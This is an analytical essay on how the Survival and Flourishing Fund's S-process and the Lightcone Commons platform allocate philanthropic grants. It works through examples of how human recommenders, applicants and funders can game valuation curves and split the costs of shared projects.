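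The recommenders then make a first pass through the applications. One of the 2026 recommenders criticized that year's round in a July 2026 post, *SFF is very suboptimal*. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, but only had to form opinions on 50. Recommenders used the software to mark proposals that interested them and to claim some for closer study. According to the post, they often worked from AI summaries, and its author probably read no application in full. The author also blamed AI for the applicants' confusing short names in the software, but SFC said its staff had assigned those by hand.

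### Drawing the curves

In 2021 each curve had three settings. The *first-dollar value* was how much good the first dollar would do. The *last useful dollar* was the point at which more money would achieve nothing. *Concavity* controlled how the curve bent between the first dollar and the last useful one. The developers planned to let recommenders enter any curve that falls as funding rises.

The units of value are arbitrary. A recommender who doubled all their first-dollar values would make the same grants, because the software compares each person's projects only with one another. Recommenders therefore only need to judge, for instance, that the first dollar to one project would do 25 percent more good than the first dollar to another, without estimating how much either would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

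Suppose a recommender has $200,000 to give and likes two projects. The value of a dollar to Project A falls in a straight line from 10 to 0 over $200,000, and the value of a dollar to Project B falls from 8 to 0 over $400,000. The simulated recommender gives $1,000 at a time (the step that SFF used in 2021) to whichever project has the higher marginal value. The first $40,000 all goes to A, which brings its marginal value down to 8. After that the money goes to both, with $5 for B for every $2 for A, because B's curve is less steep. If *a* and *b* are the two grants in thousands of dollars, the money runs out when

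10 − 0.05*a* = 8 − 0.02*b*, with *a* + *b* = 200

A therefore gets about $85,700 and B about $114,300, and the last dollar to each is worth 5.71. B gets more than A, even though its first dollar is worth less, because it can use more money.

If the curves are right, no other split would do more good. Moving a dollar from one project to the other helps only if it is worth more there, and the simulation stops when the next dollar is worth the same at both. The total good is the sum of the areas under the two curves, each measured up to the size of that project's grant. Here the total is about 1.457 million units. An even split would produce 1.45 million, so a small mistake in the amounts makes little difference. Overlooking A and giving everything to B would produce only 1.2 million.

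The other two settings can matter as much as the first-dollar value. Suppose the recommender bends A's curve upwards, so that after *x* dollars the next dollar is worth 10 × (1 − (*x*/200,000)²). The ends of the curve stay the same, but the dollar halfway along is now worth 7.5 instead of 5. A's grant rises to $120,000 and B's falls to $80,000. If the recommender instead keeps the line straight but moves A's last useful dollar from $200,000 to $400,000, A gets about $133,000. An applicant can gain from a claim that it could use a very large sum, even if it never receives close to that much.

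Some recommenders find these settings hard to use. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes one who, in 2026, at first drew curves that all reached zero by $1.7 million, as if no applicant could make good use of more. That recommender extended some of the curves after the post's author objected. A recommender from that round who thought the post might be about them replied that the numbers made more sense in context, but endorsed the post as a whole.

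A falling curve also describes some projects poorly. If a group needs $100,000 to hire its only researcher, $50,000 may be useless to it. The true value of its first dollar is then close to zero, and a simulation based only on the value of the next $1,000 would never start funding it. The recommender can avoid this by drawing a flat line, at the average value per dollar, up to $100,000. But the budget may then run out when the group has $60,000, and somebody has to notice this and either complete the grant or cancel it.

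In 2021, recommenders could also give money to *hold*, a virtual organisation that returned it to the funders for later rounds. They drew a curve for hold as they did for any applicant. If the recommender in the example thinks a dollar held back is always worth 6, A gets $80,000, B gets $100,000 and the remaining $20,000 goes back to the funders. The option mattered because money was plentiful compared with the projects that recommenders knew and liked. A single recommender given the full budget would probably have returned a substantial part of it, but the group spent nearly all of it because its members liked different projects.

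### Discussion and the deadline

Recommenders revise their curves throughout the round. The 2021 group held four meetings, each lasting hours, and its members talked to one another and to applicants in between. At the second meeting they voted on which projects to discuss, with the help of software that showed where they disagreed. They later concentrated on questions that could still change a grant, and spent little time refining curves for projects that had no real chance of funding.

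One recommender with enough money can fund a project alone, so a project doesn't need the whole group's support. Discussion still matters because it can attract new supporters or put off existing ones. Recommenders can also read each other's notes, which helps them learn from people who know a subject better but makes the process easier to game.

Recommenders finalize their curves at the end of the last meeting, before they know how much money they will direct or how much of each project's needs the other recommenders will cover. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that recommenders have to set priorities over a much wider range of spending than they are likely to control, because other people may pay for the projects at the top of their list.

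### Simulating several recommenders together

Suppose a second recommender also has $200,000. They agree with the first about A, see no value in B, and value a third project, C, exactly as the first recommender values B. If the two made their grants without knowing about each other, A would get $85,700 from each, and its last dollar would be worth only 1.43. In the simulation they take turns, and each step counts everything a project has already received. A ends up with $100,000, half from each recommender, while B and C get $150,000 each. The last dollar to every project is then worth 5.

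A recommender can also end up giving nothing to a project they like. Suppose the second recommender starts A's curve at 5 instead of 10 and everything else stays the same. All of their $200,000 now goes to C. By the time C's marginal value has fallen to 5, the first recommender has given A so much that the second values another dollar there at only about 3.2. A zero in SFF's published results is therefore weak evidence that the recommenders disliked the project.

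The funder's curves determine how much money each recommender directs. They have the same three settings, applied to people instead of projects, so the first-dollar value is what the funder expects from the first dollar a recommender controls. At each step, the software gives the next $1,000 to the recommender with the highest marginal value for the funder, and the simulated recommender passes it on to a project. If a funder gave two recommenders the curves of Projects A and B, with all dollar amounts ten times larger, they would direct $857,000 and $1.143 million of a $2 million budget. In 2021, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much in grants as the least influential, or three times as much including money sent to hold.

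### The funder's last move

The funder sets the final versions of these curves after reading the recommenders' notes and, if they wish, watching recordings of the discussions. They can also set the total budget then. Habryka told Chen that the funder has a slider to try budgets of $1 million, $2 million, $3 million or nothing, and can see which grants each extra million would fund. Someone who had planned to give $2 million could decide to give $200,000 instead, based on the quality of the reasoning. Habryka also expects the funder to watch for recommenders who rank a good organisation low in the hope that others will fund it.

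In 2024 Tallinn could also change individual grants before settling the amounts, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). Funders can make grants that the process did not support, and can talk to recommenders outside it at any time. These powers go well beyond the veto that usually hurts the funder in Dessein's model. But an S-process funder has more reason to keep control, because the funder can compare the arguments of a dozen people, which no single recommender's curves take fully into account. SFF's results give the amounts after any changes by Tallinn, so outsiders can't tell how often he overrode the simulation.

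SFF then publishes a list of grants, with the amount that each group of recommenders contributed. A speculation grant counts towards the final sum. If it was larger than what the round recommended, the applicant keeps all of it. Some recommendations never become grants, because the paperwork is too difficult or slow.

Recommenders can remain anonymous, as six of the twelve did in 2024 and three of the twelve in 2025. They may publish the first and final versions of their own curves if they protect applicants' privacy and the identity of anonymous colleagues. They can also publicly disendorse a grant, which SFF marks with an asterisk. Two asterisks did not prevent recommendations of $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute in 2024 or $667,000 for the company Ovelle Bio in 2025. SFF designed the process to favour projects that excite at least one recommender, and warns readers not to treat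 the results as the group's average opinion.

### Tracks and the synthetic mean recommender

In 2024 SFF divided its twelve recommenders into three tracks. Six served on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with preventing concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with using AI to help people who lack power. Recommenders in every track could consider every eligible application. SFF also added a simulated *synthetic mean recommender*, whose curve for each project is an average of everyone else's. The table uses SFF's figures to show how much each track directed in 2024 and 2025.

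| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track (six people) | $11.78m | $14.97m |
| Freedom Track (three people) | $3.29m | $13.99m |
| Fairness Track (three people) | $2.26m | $1.80m |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $1.69m | $3.58m |
| **Recommended** | **$19.01m** | **$34.33m** |
| Speculation grants above the recommended amounts | $0.85m | $0.59m |
| **Total expected to be paid** | **$19.86m** | **$34.92m** |

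The tracks' budgets were loose. SFF expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but it directed almost $14 million. That is about $4.7 million per recommender, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track. In 2024 the Main Track had directed more per recommender, about $2 million compared with $1.1 million. Recommenders also went outside the subject of their track. Applications that asked for the Freedom Track's attention received $11.82 million in 2025 from all recommenders combined, so at least $2 million of the Freedom Track's money went to applications that had not asked for it. SFF said that recommenders crossed between tracks so much that the division by track had become less meaningful.

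The synthetic mean recommender favours projects that many recommenders like moderately. Suppose three recommenders each have a different favourite project. Each values the first dollar to their own favourite at 10 and the first dollar to the other two favourites at 0. All three value the first dollar to a fourth project at 6. The average is 3.3 for each favourite and 6 for the fourth project, so the mean recommender funds the fourth project first. Each real recommender would start with their own favourite and might run out of money before reaching the fourth. In 2024, all of the $97,000 recommended for the Future Society, an AI policy group, came from the mean recommender. In 2025, so did $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, a research organisation.

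Averaging brings back the problem of units, because recommenders who use larger numbers have more influence on the result. Suppose one recommender values the first dollar at 100 for Project A and 50 for Project B, while another values it at 1 for A and 9 for B. A plain average is 50.5 for A and 29.5 for B. If each person's values are first rescaled so that their highest is 10, the averages become 5.6 for A and 7.5 for B, and the order reverses. SFF gave everyone's curves equal weight in 2024. In 2025 it changed the weights to give every recommender equal influence, probably for this reason.

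Habryka told Chen that an AI recommender has also taken part in every round. SFF's 2024 and 2025 results have no separate column for it, so they do not show whether it directed any money.

### Matching pledges, themed rounds and the 2026 results

In 2025 SFF began offering *matching pledges*, in which the funder promises to match donations from other people up to a limit. The matching rate can vary. At 0.5, for example, the funder gives $1 for every $2 the organisation raises from others. The software boosted applicants who accepted a pledge for some or all of their money, because it counted the good that the outside donations would do. SFF hoped that this would encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF's funder.

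Pledges made up 28 percent ($9.71 million) of the $34.33 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. For some organisations the share was much higher. MIRI's recommendation of $1.607 million included $1.392 million in pledges, so it could count on only $215,000 without raising money elsewhere. PIBBSS could count on $20,000 out of $1.014 million. The 2025 total therefore overstates the growth in unconditional funding since 2024. *SFF is very suboptimal* calls pledges a good idea but doubts that most recommenders in 2026 understood how the software valued them, since SFC explained the details only at the end. Several may have left the settings at their defaults.

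SFF has also run separate rounds on single subjects. One in 2024 covered flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which are devices built into AI chips to check or enforce rules about how the chips are used. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* added three more, on climate change, animal welfare, and human self-enhancement and empowerment. Each has its own expert recommenders and an expected budget of $2–4 million from Tallinn. SFF planned to announce their results by the end of November 2026 and pay the grants by the end of March 2027.

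SFF expected to distribute $14–28 million in its 2026 Main Round, which kept the three tracks. Tallinn's share exceeded that range even without Moskovitz's contribution. SFF also exceeded its estimates in the two previous years, when it expected $5–15 million and then $10–20 million.

| Round | Total |
|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $2.01m |
| 2021 (one round) | $9.6m |
| Second half of 2023, without Lightspeed Grants | $9.16m |
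| 2024 | $19.86m |
| 2025 | $34.92m |
| 2026 Main Round | $63.13m |

The figure for 2023 comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and counts only recommendations. Such growth makes the recommenders' task harder because they draw their curves before they know the budget. If the budget in the example with Projects A and B doubles to $400,000, the value of the last dollar halves, from 5.71 to 2.86. The grants then depend more on where each curve reaches zero, and recommenders have to estimate that point largely from what applicants say they could spend.

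## How recommenders and applicants can gain by misreporting

In the S-process, a recommender can sometimes send more money to a favourite project by hiding their support for a popular one. Suppose two recommenders have $200,000 each. Both think every dollar to a shared project is worth 10 units of value, up to $200,000. Each also has a private favourite, where every dollar is worth 8 units to them and nothing to the other. If both report these values honestly, each pays $100,000 towards the shared project and spends the other $100,000 on their favourite. Each then gets 2 million units from the shared project and 800,000 from their favourite, or 2.8 million in total.

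If one of them instead reports valuing the shared project at 7, the simulation puts all of that person's money into their favourite, and the honest recommender pays for the whole shared project. The recommender who hid their support gets 3,600 and the honest one gets 2,000. This profitable lie shows that the S-process is not strategyproof. But if both hide their support, nobody funds the shared project and each gets only 1,600.

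| What one recommender gets | If the other is honest | If the other hides support |
|---|---|---|
| By being honest | 2,800 | 2,000 |
| By hiding support | 3,600 | 1,600 |

Economists call this a game of *chicken*, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each recommender wants the other to pay for the shared project, but would rather pay for it alone than see it go unfunded. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, each recommender would do better by hiding, whatever the other did. The example would become a prisoner's dilemma if each favourite were worth 12 per dollar. Each recommender would then get 3,200 if they shared the cost of the popular project and 2,400 if both ignored it, but either could gain by leaving it to the other. Neither would have to lie, because honest curves would already send all the money to the favourites.

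With favourites worth 8, hiding is the better choice for a person who thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to hide. If both hid at random with a probability of two-thirds, neither could do better by changing, and the shared project would go unfunded 44 percent of the time.

If only one of them lies, the harm is smaller. Together they still get 5,600, the same as if both were honest, but $100,000 moves from the honest recommender's favourite to the other's. The funder meant to give both recommenders equal influence, but the one who lied has in effect chosen everything except the shared project.

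To exploit such chances, a recommender needs a fair idea of what the others will do, and the S-process provides one. In *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Mowshowitz writes that towards the end of the 2021 round, he and the other recommenders could see roughly which grants were coming and how changing their own curves would alter them. Several recommenders often agreed that a project deserved money, and whoever ended up paying for it had less left for their other priorities.

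Mowshowitz found the temptation strongest when someone else was considering a grant he thought harmful. Suppose the first recommender in the example believes that each dollar to the second's favourite does 8 units of damage. If both are honest, the first recommender now gets only 2,000. If the first hides their support for the shared project, they still get 3,600, because the second must spend everything on that project and has nothing left for the harmful one. The gain from lying has doubled to 1,600, and the recommender can also justify the lie as preventing harm.

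Ranking the shared project second is less risky for a recommender than hiding their support completely. Suppose each favourite can use only $100,000, and each recommender also has another private project worth 5 per dollar. If one recommender ranks their favourite first, the honest recommender puts $100,000 into the shared project while the simulation fills that favourite. The two then split the remaining $100,000 of the shared project's cost, which leaves the misreporting recommender with $50,000 for their extra project. They get 3,050 and the honest recommender gets 2,400. If both misreport this way, each still gets 2,800, so a recommender does better by misreporting whatever the other does. This would not work under Lightcone Commons' rules, which divide a project's cost in proportion to budgets when two evaluators both want to fund it. An evaluator there saves money only by ranking the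 project so low that their budget runs out before reaching it.

In 2021, Mowshowitz suggested a way to discourage recommenders from hiding their support for a popular project so that others pay for it. The process would first fund any project that most recommenders would fund if each controlled all the money, then divide the remaining money among the recommenders. With a dozen recommenders, one person's lie would rarely change whether a popular project had majority support, so lying would usually gain nothing. With only two, either could still deny a project a majority by refusing to support it, leaving the other to pay.

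### Curves, scales and discussions

Recommenders can also misreport how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to a project. Suppose a recommender wants to give a group almost exactly $200,000, and the round ends when the next dollar anywhere is worth 5.71. If the reported value of the next dollar fell in a straight line from 10 to 0 over $200,000, the group would get about $85,700. If the recommender bends the curve so that the next dollar after *x* is worth 10 × (1 − (*x*/200,000)¹⁰), the grant rises to about $184,000. Mowshowitz calls such extreme concavity a hack, and "rather dishonest" if one takes the inputs seriously. It turns the curve back into a demand for a fixed sum, so a funder who tests a smaller budget learns little about whether the group could manage with less. But some groups do need a fixed sum, and an honest recommender would draw almost the same curve for them.

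A second distortion came from the numbers the recommenders chose for the value of the first dollar. Mowshowitz thought their real estimates should have differed by orders of magnitude between projects, but nobody entered such numbers in 2021. The recommenders did something closer to ranking the projects, which he thought was mostly because they wanted to seem reasonable or to hedge.

This can make the money do much less good. Suppose a recommender with $200,000 believes that the first dollar is worth 1,000 to one project and 10 to another, and that the value of further dollars to each falls in a straight line, reaching zero at $200,000. Honest values would give the better project about $198,000. If the recommender enters 10 and 8 instead, the better project gets about $111,000. By the recommender's own estimate, the money then does about 19 percent less good, and the recommender gains nothing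 except perhaps the appearance of moderation.

Recommenders can also gain by persuading each other during discussion. In the original two-person example, suppose the first recommender persuades the second that a dollar to the first's favourite is worth 9. After paying half the cost of the shared project, the second gives their remaining $100,000 to that favourite. The first gets 3,600, as much as from hiding support, and inspecting their curves would reveal no lie. The first may also sincerely believe the argument.

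Time in those meetings is scarce. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommenders choose topics by approval voting, so each person can back as many as they like. They can vote to discuss a rival project's weaknesses and keep quiet about those of their own. Mowshowitz says the temptations he tried to resist included steering the conversation and filtering information, and he doubts that any rule could remove them.

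Filtering works well here because silence is a clear warning only when listeners know that the adviser has the facts. In 2021, usually only one person investigated each project, and not for many hours. If the investigator said nothing about the project's finances, the others could not tell whether the investigator had found a problem or never looked.

### What applicants gain by asking for more

Applicants can gain more simply, by overstating how much money they could use. In the earlier example, a recommender divided $200,000 between Project A, which could use up to $200,000, and Project B, which could use up to $400,000. If B convinces the recommender that it could use $800,000, its grant rises from about $114,300 to $133,300, though its work is no better. A can respond by doubling its claim to $400,000.

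| | B says $400,000 | B says $800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **A says $200,000** | A $85,700, B $114,300 | A $66,700, B $133,300 |
| **A says $400,000** | A $133,300, B $66,700 | A $114,300, B $85,700 |

Each applicant gets more by exaggerating, whatever the other does. If both exaggerate, B gets less than if both had been honest, but it would get even less if it alone were honest.

The recommender has little reason to check the applicants' claims. If B exaggerates and A is honest, B's grant rises by 17 percent, but a recommender who believes B loses less than 1 percent of the good their $200,000 could have done. Even if both applicants double their claims, the loss is only about 2 percent. A recommender with a few minutes for each application would sensibly spend them judging whether the work is any good.

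The curves can also push an honest applicant to exaggerate. Mowshowitz imagines a group that has good uses for only $200,000. If the recommender enters $200,000 as the last useful dollar and keeps the default straight line, the software values the later dollars much less than the early ones. In a round that ends when the next dollar is worth half as much as this group's first, the group gets $100,000. It can double its grant by finding a reason to ask for another $200,000, for instance that it would not need to raise money next year. In 2021 he therefore advised applicants to ask for a lot and have a credible case for spending it. He added that a smaller request made a full grant more likely but capped what the group could get.

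Money was so plentiful in that round that an applicant mostly needed to convince one recommender that a grant was better than returning the money. After that, its claimed capacity could matter far more than anyone's enthusiasm. By the time of *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz was finding many excellent opportunities, so money was scarcer relative to them. But applicants still have a reason to exaggerate when money is scarcer. In the example, B's claim raises its grant by 17 percent whether the recommender has $100,000 or $400,000.

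A group that wins money this way is then under pressure to expand faster than it can manage well, because if it saves the grant, funders may conclude that it didn't need the money and give less next time. The 2021 recommenders told a few groups not to feel obliged to spend their grants soon. Mowshowitz hoped this would help but had no idea whether it would, since a group might still expect other funders to reward it for spending.

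Applicants do suffer if recommenders catch them in a false statement, though the best-documented case is disputed. ALLFED, a charity that studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe, had averaged several estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear war. Critics objected that every year without a war is evidence against the higher estimates. For example, if half of the estimates are 1 percent and half are 5 percent, the average is 3 percent in the first year but should fall to about 2.2 percent after twenty years without a war. They complained that ALLFED had failed to make this adjustment and then didn't correct the mistake when someone pointed it out.

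ALLFED replied in the comments on Mowshowitz's post that informed people disagreed about whether it was a mistake. It said the model it relied on already accounted for the absence of accidental launches, so adjusting again would count the same evidence twice. Mowshowitz and others redid the impact calculation and still found plenty of impact, but ALLFED could expect substantially less money because of the dispute. He observed that there would have been no issue if ALLFED had never made the calculation. Outsiders could check the number that lost ALLFED money, but they would find it much harder to disprove an inflated figure for how much a group could spend.

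Lightcone Commons acknowledges that there are few reliable signs of a good grant and even fewer that are hard to game. Its staff read each application when it arrives and attach star ratings, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a tool that detects AI-written text. These may help evaluators dismiss weak applications quickly, but they do not directly show how much more money a strong organisation could use well.

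### What keeps recommenders honest

Recommenders who want exactly the same things have no reason to deceive one another. If both people in the first example valued both favourites at 8, each would get 3,600 from honest reports and could not gain by lying. A funder could reduce gaming by choosing people who agree, but SFF deliberately chooses people with different outlooks, so it has to limit gaming in other ways.

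One restraint on misreporting is that other people can see the inputs. On Lightcone Commons, all funders and evaluators can see each evaluator's funding order by default, though evaluators can limit who sees their written explanations. Habryka expects evaluators who stay out of discussions to direct less money, because funders will find it harder to judge them. Visibility also leads people to disclose things that readers might otherwise hold against them. In *Lightcone Commons: what I funded and why* (November 2026), an evaluator from the first round reported that about $2 million of the $5.2 million they directed went to people they were close to or had a clear conflict of interest with. They had told the funders about these ties. SFF's stricter rules would probably have ruled out some of these recommendations.

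Funders can punish misreporting that they detect. After the 2021 round, Mowshowitz wrote that a recommender who went "sufficiently rogue" could have lost much of their allocation and any chance of being invited back. How well this deters gaming depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose again that one recommender hides their support while the other is honest. If the funder is certain to find out, halving the liar's budget cancels the gain. If discovery is uncertain but the liar loses their entire budget when caught, they get 2,000 when caught and 3,600 when not, so honesty is better for them only if the chance of discovery is above one half.

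The threat is stronger if recommenders who are caught also lose their place in future rounds. In this example, taking part in a round is worth 800 to an honest recommender, since other people would pay for the shared project anyway. If being caught also means missing one later round, a one-third chance of being caught is enough to deter them, and if it means missing three, a one-fifth chance is enough. Lightcone Commons wants evaluators to stay on from round to round, so they have more to lose than members of SFF's changing groups. They may also worry about their reputation outside the platform.

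The recommenders' own norms may matter more than any of this. Mowshowitz resolved in 2021 to enter what he believed and trust the process as far as he could, and he thought the other recommenders did the same. He also wrote that "decision theory agreed". He probably meant that people who reason alike will tend to make the same choice, in which case each should compare the 2,800 from both being honest with the 1,600 from both lying. He thought such tensions probably couldn't be removed and that recommenders needed a cooperative culture to handle them. In his 2026 post he credits SFF with getting everyone to coordinate on not gaming the system and with shutting out those who try, but he gives no examples of anyone it has shut out.

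Relying on norms conflicts with an aim of these platforms, which is partly to reduce how much donors need to trust the people directing their money. Habryka told Chen that rich donors often hand their giving to someone they have known for years, because they fear that a stranger will enrich themselves at the donor's expense, and that a system requiring less trust would be valuable. A funder who uses the S-process doesn't have to trust any one recommender very much, but must still trust the recommenders as a group to notice gaming and object to it.

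### Would anyone notice?

Mowshowitz wrote in 2026 that recommenders can game the S-process somewhat, "but not without it being obvious", which he thinks defeats the purpose of gaming it. This is plausible for crude lies. A recommender who praises a project in a meeting and then values it at zero will have to explain the discrepancy, especially as SFF's software flags large disagreements.

Smaller lies can bring larger gains. In the two-person example, a recommender only has to rate the shared project slightly below their favourite. If the favourite is worth 8, they must mark the shared project down by a little over 20 percent. If the favourite is worth 9.9, just over 1 percent is enough, and no colleague could tell that from an honest change of mind. The gain from hiding support also rises, from 800 to 990.

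Leaving out a project can also look innocent, because Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, as Mowshowitz planned to do. When a popular project is missing from an evaluator's list, other evaluators may not know whether that evaluator read the application.

It would be hard to tell whether an evaluator was hiding support for a project. One evaluator directed about $5 million in the first round, and by their own rough estimate, their choices had the second-lowest correlation with the main picks. They left out many of the most popular projects, sometimes because they thought a political group was talking to the wrong politicians or did not trust an advocacy group to make things better. People told them that their list had probably attracted so much money because it looked so different from the others. Other evaluators shared the cost of many of their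 choices, so the money was enough to fund the first $11.2 million of their list. Nothing in their account suggests that they were hiding support for anything, and they invited readers to criticise their reasoning. But someone who was hiding support could have produced a similar list and given similar reasons, and funders who look for unusual lists would have given them more money to direct.

The case that gaming is rare therefore rests on participants' testimony. Mowshowitz is a better witness than most because he has taken part in the process four times and criticises it freely. He can vouch for his own conduct, but he can report only what he noticed of others' conduct, and skilful gaming is the kind he would be least likely to notice.

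Mowshowitz's fullest account also comes from the 2021 round, when good projects were scarcer than money and recommenders had unusually little to gain by hiding support. If each recommender in the example had $300,000 and each favourite could use only $200,000, honest reports would fund all three projects in full, and a recommender who hid their support would only have $100,000 left over to return to the funder. In 2026, Mowshowitz would have been happy to see his choices receive far more than the round had to give, so each dollar saved on a popular project could go to something else he wanted to fund.

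SFF could look for gaming by comparing early and final versions of recommenders' curves, if it keeps both. An honest recommender has no reason to lower a project's curve just because someone else has decided to fund it, since the simulation already accounts for other people's money. If recommenders often cut their support for a project soon after a colleague raised theirs, and their notes gave no new reason, that would be evidence that they were hiding how much they valued the project. This check would miss anyone who guessed from the start what the others would fund.

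## Splitting the cost of a project among several funders

Like recommenders, funders can leave popular projects to one another. Investors in a startup want to be early because early money buys the most equity. Donors receive no equity, so each would rather give last, as Lightcone Commons points out. If others have already paid for a project, the last donor has more money left for things that only they care about. Economists call this *free-riding*, which means benefiting from something while leaving others to pay for it.

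Funders who wait for each other to pay can lose as much from the delay as they save. Suppose two funders would each be willing to give a research group the $100,000 it needs, and each considers a month's delay as bad as losing $5,000. Whoever gives first pays for everything. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. In its symmetric equilibrium, each funder gives in at a rate of about 5 percent a month, because a 5 percent chance that the other will pay, saving them $100,000, just makes up for another month's delay. The group then waits ten months on average. Each funder expects to pay $50,000 and to lose another $50,000 from the delay, so neither expects to do better than by paying the whole sum on the first day. In other equilibria, one funder pays immediately because they are sure the other never will, so funders can benefit from a reputation for being hard to persuade.

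If the two funders could agree to pay $50,000 each, the group would have its money at once. Lightcone Commons is meant to automate such agreements.

### How the platform divides a bill

Each funder on the platform enters a *funding order*, a list of what they would pay for, starting with what they value most. For each item, they also enter how far they would fund it before the next one becomes just as good. The items can be projects or evaluators. Evaluators enter funding orders too, but only for projects. When several people want to fund the same item, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

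Suppose Funder A has $2 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000, while Funder B has $1 million and wants it to receive up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000 two to one, and B alone pays the remaining $50,000.

| | Funder A | Funder B | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,700 | $33,300 | $100,000 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| **Total** | **$66,700** | **$83,300** | **$150,000** |

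The same rule applies when the money passes through evaluators. If A and B both want one evaluator to direct up to $600,000, A supplies $400,000 and B supplies $200,000. If that evaluator and a second evaluator with $300,000 both want a project to receive $90,000 in total, the first pays $60,000, of which $40,000 is A's money.

Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to write their orders as if each were the only funder in the round, so they do not have to guess what others will fund. As in the S-process, though, their priorities have to extend well beyond their own budgets.

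Under the platform's rule, a funder's share of each dollar depends only on their budget and whether they want to fund the project that far, not on how much they value it. A barely wants the project to get its hundred-thousandth dollar, but still pays two-thirds of that dollar because A has the larger budget. Charging funders according to how much they value the project would give them all a reason to understate that value.

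A's $66,700 also makes no difference to what this project receives, because B wants it to have $150,000 regardless and would pay all of it if the project ranked high enough in B's order. A's money instead frees $66,700 of B's budget for whatever comes next on B's list. A funder who wants to know what their contribution achieved therefore has to look at the bottom of the other funders' lists as well as at the projects on their own list.

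### From browsing to a binding promise

The platform is open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. New funders first have a call with Habryka, who wants to know that they will treat applications as sensitive and have a substantial chance of distributing at least $50,000 in the coming round. They can then read every application and almost every evaluation before promising anything, and simulate how the bill would change if they joined. They can leave at any time before the round ends.

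If A leaves, B's simulated bill for the project rises from $83,300 to $150,000. B's total spending stays the same, so $66,700 worth of projects at the end of B's list lose their funding. B could respond by lowering the project's limit to $100,000 or by leaving as well. Whenever a funder changes their budget or order, all the others can change theirs in response, and the round closes only when everyone has explicitly approved their own final grants.

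Such revisions might never end. Suppose A will support a group only if another funder also does, as a sign of quality, while B wants to support only groups that nobody else will fund. If B funds the group, A joins, so B leaves. A then leaves too, and B comes back. Habryka thinks cycles are very unlikely, but would respond to one by arranging a compromise or removing a funder from the round. Without the power to remove funders, any one of them could also hold up the round by withholding approval until another agreed to pay more.

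Once the funders have locked in their decisions, each promises to send the money within two months. If A locks in and then fails to pay, B still owes only $83,300, and the project is $66,700 short. The platform would try to find a replacement and bar A from all future rounds. The ban is a serious penalty for someone who plans to give every quarter, but a donor who meant to take part only once loses only their reputation.

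No funder or evaluator can block a grant that someone else wants to make. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to share the cost of the things they agree on, and a veto would let one of them demand concessions in return for not using it. But without one, two funders with opposite aims can spend money cancelling out each other's work. The platform's nonprofit and company, which can send money on a funder's behalf, may refuse to handle a grant, but the funder can still pay the group directly.

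### Ways to pay less

These rules remove the reason to wait within a round, since nobody can commit first and leave the others with a smaller bill, but a funder can still gain by hiding support. If A leaves the project off their list, B pays for everything, and A has $66,700 more to spend elsewhere.

A funder can also reduce their share without hiding anything on their list. Suppose A and B both want to fund a set of projects that cost $900,000. If A's budget is $2 million and B's is $1 million, A pays $600,000 and has $1.4 million left for other priorities. If A instead brings only $1 million to the platform and gives the other $1 million directly to projects that B doesn't want, each pays $450,000 towards the shared projects. A then has $1.55 million for other priorities, and B has $150,000 less than before. A also avoids up to $50,000 in fees. A has entered nothing false, and B would notice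 only by finding out how much A gives elsewhere.

Funders could even skip a round in which many popular groups have applied. Or they could read everyone's evaluations, see which projects the others will cover, and leave to fund their own favourites directly. The platform lets people see all this before they commit because newcomers would otherwise have little reason to trust it, but this means they can also see which projects would be funded without their money.

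Mowshowitz thinks the splitting rule is good enough that people can act honestly and things will go well, and Lightcone Commons describes it as imperfect but "good enough". It is certainly better than a war of attrition, in which honest funders have no way to share the cost. Whether funders will keep bringing their full budgets is harder to predict, and depends partly on how much they care what the others think of them.

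Free-riding is also possible between platforms. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants ran rounds at the same time, with different recommenders but similar applicants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, so it made little difference which one paid. SFF counted overlapping money as recommended by Lightspeed Grants but distributed by SFF or its sister company. In 2026 Tallinn and Moskovitz were again funding two processes, SFF's Main Round and Lightcone Commons. But the smaller funders on Lightcone Commons had their own money at stake and could reasonably have left SFF to fund a popular group.

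### The first round

When the platform opened in July 2026, Habryka published a tentative list of contributions, which any of the funders could still withdraw.

| Funder | Tentative contribution |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10m, if others gave $10m |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5m |
| Anonymous donor | At least $3m |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $2m |
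| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2m |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | About $200,000 |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | About $100,000 |

These sums add up to about $24.3 million, of which $14.3 million came from funders other than Tallinn. If Moskovitz had withdrawn his $5 million, the others' total would have fallen to about $9.3 million, releasing Tallinn from his promise to give $10 million. Moskovitz's decision therefore affected $15 million of the round, which gave him a good reason not to leave the funding to others. No other single withdrawal would have released Tallinn. But the strength of the condition depended on how willing Tallinn was to withhold his $10 million, and he could have given it to many of the same groups through SFF.

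At least seven evaluators had agreed to take part by then: Habryka, Mowshowitz, Soares, Parikh, Eliezer Yudkowsky (who co-founded MIRI), Yafah Edelman (of the research organisation Epoch AI) and the writer Elizabeth Van Nostrand. Two of the seven came from MIRI, and Parikh also ran both funds on the list.

The round grew to about $45 million, well beyond this plan. It also seems to have run late, since Habryka had meant to announce the recommendations by about 23 October and none had appeared by 1 November. Later in November, Lightcone Commons announced that the grants were settled and published a report on the round.

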